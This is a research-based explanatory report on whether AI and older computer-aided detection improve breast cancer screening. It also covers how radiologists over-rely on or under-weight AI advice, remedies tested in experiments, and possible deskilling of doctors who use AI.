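The same few conditions should decide whether a second opinion from software helps in any field where people look for problems.

- The hit rate has to be high enough to outweigh the harm from misses. The required level depends on how much people rely on the software, so no single figure will do for every field.
- Flags have to be precise enough for people to take them seriously. Precision measured on a test set full of problems has to be recalculated for the prevalence that people will meet at work.
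- The software has to catch problems that people miss. A buyer can test this by running it on its own staff's past mistakes, as Burhenne's team did for CAD, but the test should include the subtle ones.
- Checking a flag has to cost less than it is worth. The expected benefit is the chance that the flag is right multiplied by the value of catching the problem. At a precision of 1 in 445 and three seconds a check, a radiologist spends about 22 minutes for each correct prompt. If each check took an hour, the same precision would cost 445 hours.
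- People need to find out fairly soon when the software was wrong. A reader with 5,000 screening cases a year sees about 25 cancers. If the software's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, it would miss about five of them a year instead of two or three, and she might not hear about some of those for years. Strigini and colleagues thought that readers might see too few such failures to notice a change in their rate.
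- It should help if the person reaches a judgement before seeing the software's output, because she then has to search the whole case herself. This works only if she searches as carefully as she would without software, and it does not stop her from switching to a wrong answer afterwards, as some radiologists did in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues.

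## Has newer AI improved breast screening, and why?

Newer AI has improved breast screening in parts of Europe, at least on the measures available so far. In Sweden and Germany, radiologists who used it found more cancers than pairs of radiologists who did not, with little or no increase in false alarms. The Swedish radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. This is probably mainly because the software is much more accurate than film-era CAD, although every study also changed several other things. Nobody yet knows how many of the extra cancers would have harmed the women who had them.

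### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

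For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on, which they were told to do at the end of the reading. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of that group, so they were not simply following the software.

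*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added data on interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The table gives their numbers, calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
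| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls rose by 83 and cancers found by 76, or about one extra recall for each extra cancer, compared with 19 and 25 in the American sequential-reading studies of CAD. False alarms barely changed, so the radiologists must have become better at telling cancer from normal tissue, not just more willing to recall women.

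The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presented this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial narrowly met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

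Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly identical. Most of the 65 extra cancers would probably otherwise have been found later, or never.

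The benefit seems to have grown during the trial. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women found a 20% increase in detection. The final figure was 29%, so the increase among the remaining women must have been more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and coming to trust it, but the jump is based on so few cancers that chance could also explain much of it.

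### An alert after the reader clears a case

PRAIM, a German study published in 2025, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. It was much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues compared ordinary double reading with double reading in which at least one radiologist used software from the company Vara.

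The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their list of cases before they began reading. It also rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but radiologists did not see that rating at first. If a radiologist cleared one of these cases, an alert marked the suspicious area, and she had to confirm or change her decision.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. The most optimistic estimate for CAD was 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts for each extra cancer. The median reading time for the highly suspicious cases was 99 seconds, so reading 11 such cases would take about 18 minutes.

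Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This probably overstates the benefit, because each woman had a second reader who might have noticed the cancer independently. Radiologists might also have caught some of these cancers themselves if they had not been expecting an alert. Unlike the sequential-reading studies of CAD, PRAIM had a comparison group that could reveal such a drop in radiologists' own detection.

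The AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher than the comparison group's (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and its recall rate was slightly lower. Both results depend on a large statistical adjustment.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
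| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI. Some used Vara's viewer to read the cases the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. As a result, the AI group had easier cases. To adjust for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists involved.

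PRAIM also tested its method on a comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and correctly found almost no effect. But the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. PRAIM makes a real gain in detection likely, but the size of the gain is much less certain than in MASAI.

### Did readers relax when the AI tagged a case as normal?

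A "normal" tag could encourage a radiologist to skim. In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for cases tagged normal and 30 seconds for cases with neither a tag nor an alert. The difference may only mean that normal cases are easier to read, and the study could not time radiologists working without AI. The cancers that readers found among cases tagged normal are more worrying.

| Cases that the AI tagged normal | AI group | Comparison group |
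|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Readers in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers at the comparison group's rate, 16 more than they did. Complacency or chance could explain the shortfall. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.3 to 1.0, so the data are barely compatible with no difference.

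The two groups of cases may also have differed. If a tagged case looked doubtful to a radiologist, she might have read it in her usual software, which would have moved some cancers into the comparison group. These counts are not adjusted for such choices.

The consensus figures are evidence that the tag did not make readers complacent. If readers had been skimming tagged cases, we would expect them to have sent fewer to a conference, but they sent about the same share and recalled slightly more women. Researchers could settle the question during follow-up by counting the interval cancers among the tagged cases in each group. Even if the tag did cause readers to miss 16 cancers, the alerts would probably have more than offset that loss.

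### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

If a normal tag is reliable enough, a programme could save more time by not reading the tagged cases at all. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists who read those cases made 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or 95 recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read them, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls 15% lower.

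A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a similar approach on 31,301 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. In the AI approach, no radiologist read the mammograms that the software classified as low risk, about two-thirds of the total. Every mammogram also went through standard double reading, so differences between women could not affect the comparison.

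The AI approach increased both detection and recalls by about 15%. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* reports that the AI approach missed 11 cancers, compared with 54 for double reading. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, the software used in the trial.

Since detection and recall rose by the same proportion, the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. This is better than would be expected, because readers normally recall the most suspicious cases first, so extra recalls tend to find cancer less often. Whether a service would accept more recalls in exchange for detecting more cancers depends on how many women it already recalls and how short of radiologists it is.

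This approach removes automation bias for the unread cases, because there is no reader to mislead. But if the software misses a cancer in one of those cases, nobody will catch it.

### AI as one of the two readers

The gains have been smaller when AI replaced one of the two radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues.

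Two British studies from March 2026 suggest why such gains may be modest. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated what would happen if Google's software replaced one of the two human readers. Detection would rise by 18% to 20%, depending on which cases a service sends to arbitration. Total reader time would fall by 32%, but arbitration readings would rise by 60%.

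*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) then tested the arbitration step with real people. Two Google employees, Xi and Golden (2026), report the results in a post, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 past cases from a group of 45,602 women. With AI as the second reader, sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two people, and reading took 36% to 44% less time. But the study did not find the large gain in the earlier estimate.

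Better software does not help a woman if the person making the final decision rejects its correct advice. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer. Most of these were interval cancers or cancers that doctors found at the next screening, so they were hard to see on the original mammogram. Readers in the British study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson likewise dismissed most of CAD's correct prompts for cancers they had missed.

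Arbitrators can also find a useful flag among many useless ones. GEMINI, another British study, used AI as an additional reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI flagged 1,345 cases, from which senior readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. That is one cancer per 122 flags, a far lower rate than the German alert's, but the readers dismissed most flags quickly. They rejected over half after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 cases, including ten of the 11 cancers.

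### Why has newer AI done better than CAD?

No study has isolated the cause of the gains. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, sorts the uses of AI into independent second readers, triage, and marks on the image. MASAI combined triage with marks, and PRAIM combined a normal tag with a late alert. Kristina Lång, a senior member of the MASAI team, described work to separate the ways AI changed the radiologists' decisions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Until that work is complete, the best available method is to ask which differences between newer AI and CAD could plausibly have produced the gains.

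#### More accurate software

Film-era CAD looked for features its designers had specified, whereas newer systems learn from examples. Vara's developers trained their system on more than two million images, with biopsy results among the labels, and it can also use a woman's earlier mammograms. In the Google study, the AI alone was more sensitive than the first human reader, with no loss of specificity. It also detected a quarter of the interval cancers that the two original readers had missed.

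The closest comparison between older CAD and newer AI is between the CADET II and MASAI trials. In CADET II, an English trial, one reader with CAD did only as well as two readers. In MASAI, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than double reading. Two readers examined the riskiest 7% of cases in the AI group, but that cannot explain the gain, because every woman in the other group had two readers. The most obvious difference between the trials is that MASAI used better software.

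#### Fewer and better flags

CAD placed about two prompts on the average mammogram. In PRAIM, an alert appeared in fewer than one case in 100, and only when the radiologist had just cleared the case, so radiologists spent no time on alerts for cancers they had already found. There was one cancer for every 11 alerts, which is often enough to give a radiologist good reason to look again.

This advantage depends on accuracy, since developers can make any software flag fewer cases by raising its threshold. Raising CAD's threshold would have made it miss many cancers. GEMINI suggests that flagging few cases is helpful but not essential, at least when experienced readers are specifically assigned to check the flagged cases.

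#### Triage and deliberate reliance

Triage explains most of the saved work in MASAI. It cannot by itself explain the higher detection rate, since removing a second reader from 93% of cases should, if anything, lower it. The risk score must have changed how the remaining readers worked, or the marks must have shown them cancers they had overlooked.

The MASAI team intended the score to have this effect. Hernström and colleagues call it a "beneficial bias" because readers who know a case is low risk should raise fewer false alarms, and those who know it is high risk should miss fewer cancers. Eisemann and colleagues similarly suggest that the normal tag may reduce recalls through automation bias. The CAD label, by contrast, instructed readers not to be reassured by a missing prompt.

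Relying on the software makes more sense when the cases it tags as normal rarely contain cancer. Across both groups in PRAIM, readers found cancer in about one in 5,800 cases tagged normal and one in 70 of the others. The first figure leaves out cancers that both the software and the readers missed, so the true risk is higher. But even if the readers had missed nine cancers for every one they found in the cases tagged normal, the risk in those cases would have been about one in 580, well below the average for all the women.

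AI risk scores can also help without changing how anyone reads a mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women who had clear mammograms but whom AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The trial used AI to select women for MRI, a more sensitive test, which then found the cancers.

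#### Order of reading and the European setting

In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists examined the images before seeing any marks. This may have kept the marks from influencing their own search, but it cannot be the main reason for the better results, because CAD's instructions required the same order. Radiologists could also see some of the AI's output from the start, namely the risk score in MASAI and the normal tag in PRAIM.

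The European setting probably helped, because consensus meetings can overrule false alarms and low recall rates may leave more cancers for software to flag. The double-reading group in MASAI recalled only 1.9% of women, compared with about 9% in the large American study of digital mammograms. But CADET II took place in a similar setting and did not find more cancers, so the setting cannot explain the whole difference.

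An American trial called PRISM should show how much the order and the setting matter. The University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses are leading it, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*. It will cover about 400,000 mammograms, most of them 3D, at six medical centres, according to a later UCLA Health article. A computer will randomly assign each mammogram to be read with or without AI. The software is again Transpara, according to Healthcare Innovation's *How Effective Could AI Be as a Co-Pilot in Reading Mammography?* (2025).

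According to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists in the AI group will first see a one-page AI report with the overall risk. The trial began in October 2025, and its main data collection should end in March 2028. If detection improves without many more recalls, the benefit does not depend on a European programme or on the radiologist looking first without AI. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the order of reading, the setting and the type of image all differ from MASAI.

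### Do the extra cancers matter?

The most serious objection to the European results is that some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. Critics raised the same objection when CAD increased the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS).

PRAIM gives the most cause for concern. After adjustment, radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it, so DCIS made up more than half of the extra cancers. Invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The invasive cancers also shifted towards slower-growing types, with the least aggressive grade up 30% and the most aggressive down 29%. Better detection should not reduce the number of aggressive cancers found, so that fall may be due to chance, given the many comparisons, or to differences between the two groups that remained after adjustment.

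The MASAI results are better but still mixed. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. None of the extra DCIS was low-grade, and just over half was high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the group without AI. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were lowest-grade, the kind least likely to harm a woman in her lifetime.

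The number of large tumours is a better guide to benefit, because finding dangerous cancers early should leave fewer to grow. Counting both screening and interval cancers, the AI group in MASAI had 82 invasive tumours that were larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise advanced, compared with 96 in the double-reading group. The difference favours AI but could easily be due to chance.

The next round of screening would be a stronger test. If AI found cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find next time. If many of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms or grown enough for a reader to notice, the drop will be much smaller. MASAI's published results cover only one round. AJMC, a journal on managed care, also lists among the trial's limits that it took place in one country and that its radiologists were experienced. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read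 more than 5,000 examinations a year.

The results also come from very few products. Transpara is the program in MASAI, the Spanish trial and PRISM, and MASAI used mammography machines from only one manufacturer. Another program, or the same program in another clinic, could perform differently. When Google's researchers connected their software to 12 London screening sites, without letting it affect any patient's care, they found that current images differed from the older ones used in training and had to adjust the threshold for flagging a case. The British trial EDITH will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

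Company involvement is another reason to give MASAI more weight than PRAIM. Vara paid for PRAIM and took part in its design, data collection, interpretation and writing. Three of the authors were Vara employees with stock options. But Eisemann and colleagues published PRAIM's data and analysis code, so other researchers can check the adjustment. Swedish public funds and cancer charities paid for MASAI and had no part in its design or analysis.

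## Can training, display or accountability prevent over-reliance?

Some changes to training, display and accountability have reduced over-reliance in laboratory experiments, but none has eliminated it. The most promising changes are showing the software's opinion only when the reader asks for it and withholding it until she has looked for herself. Warnings mostly help people reject false flags and are much less helpful for catching problems the software misses.

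### How radiologists weigh AI advice

A remedy has to correct the mistake people make, which isn't always trusting the AI too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. For some cases they also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, and for some they saw the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored every answer against the average opinion of five specialists.

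By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the two would have had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. But the radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI than without it, whereas the clinical history cut their average error by 4%.

Seeing the AI's estimates narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18%, so they had not ignored it. The AI improved their answers when its estimate indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but worsened them when its estimate fell in the uncertain middle range. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

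Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both had examined the same X-ray. The underlying model is:

log odds after seeing the AI = *d* × log odds before + *b* × log strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the evidence is the number by which the AI's result multiplies the odds that the abnormality is present. Someone who correctly combined the AI's evidence with her own reading would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to that reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. The model fitted best on the assumption that radiologists counted all of the AI's evidence as new.

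Suppose that 10% of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist puts the chance at 60% for one patient, and the AI puts it at 40%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the right answer is probably somewhere between the two. But compared with the 10% starting point, the AI's 40% looks like evidence in favour of the abnormality, because it multiplies the odds by six. If the radiologist treated this as new evidence and gave it full weight, she would go from 60% to 90%. With the estimated weights, she goes up to about 69%, which is the wrong direction even though she gives the AI too little weight.

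Giving the AI too little weight would do no harm by itself, since radiologists would still adjust their judgment in the right direction, only by less than they should. The harm comes from double counting, and simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more would make that worse. This explanation is less certain than the result itself, because the researchers did not preregister their model. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave the AI too little weight, in a separate experiment on how they respond to AI recommendations.

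These findings are compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice misled radiologists, because someone can give AI too little weight on average and still follow it in some cases where it is wrong.

#### Who benefits?

Hospitals may struggle to tell in advance which radiologists need help. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists from the same project and found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who benefited. The AI's accuracy did matter, as radiologists did worse when its estimates were further from the truth.

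Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and large gains when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Luck in the unaided readings explains the difference, and it may also explain part of the harm that Povyakalo and colleagues found among the best readers.

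According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) examined this question using the radiologists' data. If the finding holds up, feedback on radiologists' own mistakes might be as valuable as training on the software's mistakes.

Radiologists' reliance also changes as they get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all of them. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and agreement rates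 alone can't show which. Patient mortality did not change, but deference to the AI could have harmed some patients without measurably affecting mortality.

### Warning people about the software's mistakes

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the software can be wrong. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in reading mammograms. After a short lesson, they searched mammograms on which the software correctly marked 60% of the cancers. Half of the participants first read a message about the benefits of the software's prompts, and the other half read a warning.

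In the first experiment, a mild warning that prompts could make people miss a cancer had no effect. In the second, one group received a much stronger warning that prompts were often wrong and should be ignored. When a prompt was in the wrong place, this group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the group that had read about the benefits. The warning did not make them miss more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly.

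Half of the mammograms in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson reduced the share to one in ten, the strong warning still cut false alarms but no longer cut missed cancers. Cancer is about 20 times rarer still in real screening. The comparison may also overstate the warning's effect, because the other group's message told them to use the prompts.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an older flight-simulation experiment that found the same pattern. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs with a monitoring aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Each person or pair had six chances to overlook an event the aid had missed and six to follow a wrong instruction.

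| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error and told to check | 2.59 |

Only the students who had learned about the errors did significantly better than the first group, and they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The training made no difference to how often students caught events that the aid missed. Neither adding the word "verify" to each instruction nor having a second person present reduced either kind of error, though the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

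Warnings probably have the same limit as experience, which also protects readers better against false flags than against missed problems.

The radiologists in Agarwal's study had fairly thorough training by the standards of these experiments. They learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to answer questions correctly before they could start. They still made both errors. Training in how to combine the AI's estimate with their own might work better, since that was the step they got wrong.

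### Showing the software's opinion only on request

When readers miss a cancer despite a prompt, they have usually seen it and dismissed it, so some researchers redesigned CAD to help with judgement instead of search. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, published in 2010, tested a display that showed no prompts until the reader clicked on a spot she was unsure about. If the software had found that spot suspicious, it outlined the spot and showed a score, leaving the rest of the image unmarked.

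Four screening radiologists and five other trained readers examined 120 cases with and without this display. The original screening had missed all 40 cancers in these cases. The researchers measured the average share of cancers that readers located while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of the normal cases.

| | Without CAD | CAD on request | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
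| Other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The gain for all nine readers was statistically significant, and reading took about the same time. In a later experiment, CAD on request again improved accuracy, while ordinary prompts made no difference.

The evidence for radiologists is weaker, because there were only four of them and one did worse with the display. The last column shows the results if a computer had averaged each reader's suspicion score with the software's. The radiologists would have gained more from this averaging than they did from seeing the software's scores and deciding for themselves. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits Agarwal's finding that radiologists are poor at combining their own judgment with the AI's.

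This design removes the distraction of false prompts elsewhere on the image, but it can't help with a cancer the reader never notices. The software correctly marked cancer in 41 places, and on average the radiologists neither clicked on nor reported six or seven of them. The design may not prevent false reassurance either. The software failed to mark seven of the 40 cancers, and a reader who clicks on a cancer and sees no mark is misled in the same way as by a missing prompt.

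### Requiring a judgement first

Another way to protect readers' own judgement is to make them commit to it before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this online with 199 people, using a task that needed no expertise. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

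Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The researchers call these three methods "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to force people to think. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
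| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. But it did not improve their overall score, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%). If that small loss is real, cognitive forcing would do more harm than good with very accurate software, because the software would rarely be wrong. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting. Participants tended to dislike the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes.

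The timing of prompts seems to matter for mammograms too. Kunar and Watson report that people in Kunar's earlier experiment, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, missed fewer cancers when prompts appeared after they had examined the image than when prompts were there from the start.

The evidence from radiologists is less encouraging. Giving their own opinion first did not protect the radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. Agarwal's estimates of the two errors come partly from 35 radiologists who had judged every case unaided just before seeing the AI's estimates, so judging first may not prevent those errors either.

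### Explanations and confidence scores

People can miss bad advice even when it comes with an explanation. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, every suggestion came with estimates of how much carbohydrate a replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. People who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and rarely examine its content.

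Confidence scores have not prevented over-reliance either. Some of Buçinca's participants saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every abnormality, so they could tell when the AI was uncertain, yet those were the cases where it made them worse. Taib's readers may even have found low scores reassuring. Readers can see from a score how sure the AI is, but they also need to know how much of the AI's evidence they have already taken into account.

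### Accountability, records and lawsuits

People might check the software more carefully if they had to answer for their mistakes. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students in a flight simulation made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not have this effect.

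The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change the AI's effect. Extra pressure may add little because professionals are already trying about as hard as they can.

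Accountability can also backfire if it makes disagreeing with the software feel risky. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They worked first without AI, then three times with results from a sham AI that was deliberately wrong about 12 of the patients. The researchers varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on file.

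| | Problems missed when the AI missed them | False alarms when the AI raised them |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised significantly more false alarms when they believed the AI's results would stay on file. They missed fewer problems when the suspicious area was outlined, perhaps because they could see what had triggered the AI's result. But with six radiologists, each figure for missed problems comes from only 24 readings. The differences between the AI conditions are also much smaller than the harm wrong advice did under every condition.

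Radiologists have some reason to worry about a record of what the AI flagged. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. Telling the jurors how often the AI was wrong weakened its influence on their verdicts.

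The participants each read a short description, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial. But if real juries react similarly, a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag faces a greater legal risk than one who acts on a false flag and orders an unnecessary test. The legally safest course for her is then to follow the flag, even when she thinks it is wrong. With film-era CAD, a radiologist who did this consistently would have recalled most of her patients.

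Deleting the AI's results would remove some of this pressure, but also make it harder for a hospital to discover that the software had started missing cancers. Giving jurors the AI's error rate seems a better solution, because it reduces the penalty for reasonably disagreeing with the AI while preserving its results.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The ranking below depends on how many experiments support each remedy, how consistent their results are, and whether professionals took part. Researchers have tested all six remedies only in laboratories or on past and simulated cases.

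| Remedy | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software's opinion only on request | Mammogram readers, laypeople | Better accuracy, but no help with overlooked areas |
| 2. Own judgement first | Laypeople, radiologists | Fewer errors among laypeople, but radiologists still switched to wrong answers |
| 3. Teaching people how the software fails | Students and other laypeople | Fewer false flags followed, with little effect on missed problems |
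| 4. Accountability for accuracy | Students, pilots, radiologists | Helped only the students |
| 5. Explanations and confidence scores | Laypeople, radiologists | No clear benefit |
| 6. Permanent record of the AI's findings | Six radiologists | More false alarms |

In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists first looked at the images without the software's marks. Both did well in practice, but neither study tested the effect of this first look separately from that of the software.

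Agarwal and colleagues favour a more radical solution, which is to stop asking people to combine the two opinions. They calculated that the best system would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who never sees the AI's estimate, depending on how confident the AI is. This avoids over-reliance, but nobody would catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it decided alone. The calculation also assumes that radiologists will keep making the same errors. If they learned to combine the evidence correctly, the best system would give many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

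### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Reliance on AI could also make doctors worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. From then on, whether the doctor used AI depended on the date of the examination.

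The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

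Doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so they missed about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused it.

Workload may be one reason, because examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and doctors in a hurry may find fewer growths. The patients may also have been different. The last row of the table gives some support to these explanations, because detection was lower than before even with the AI's help. The AI may have made up for some lost skill, but if lost skill were the only problem, detection with AI should not have fallen below the original level unless the AI was a poor substitute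 for the doctors' own attention. However, the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be chance.

Even if AI caused the fall in detection, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the highlighting was absent, which could be easier to reverse. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, follow doctors at the others over the same period, and check whether detection recovered once AI was withdrawn.

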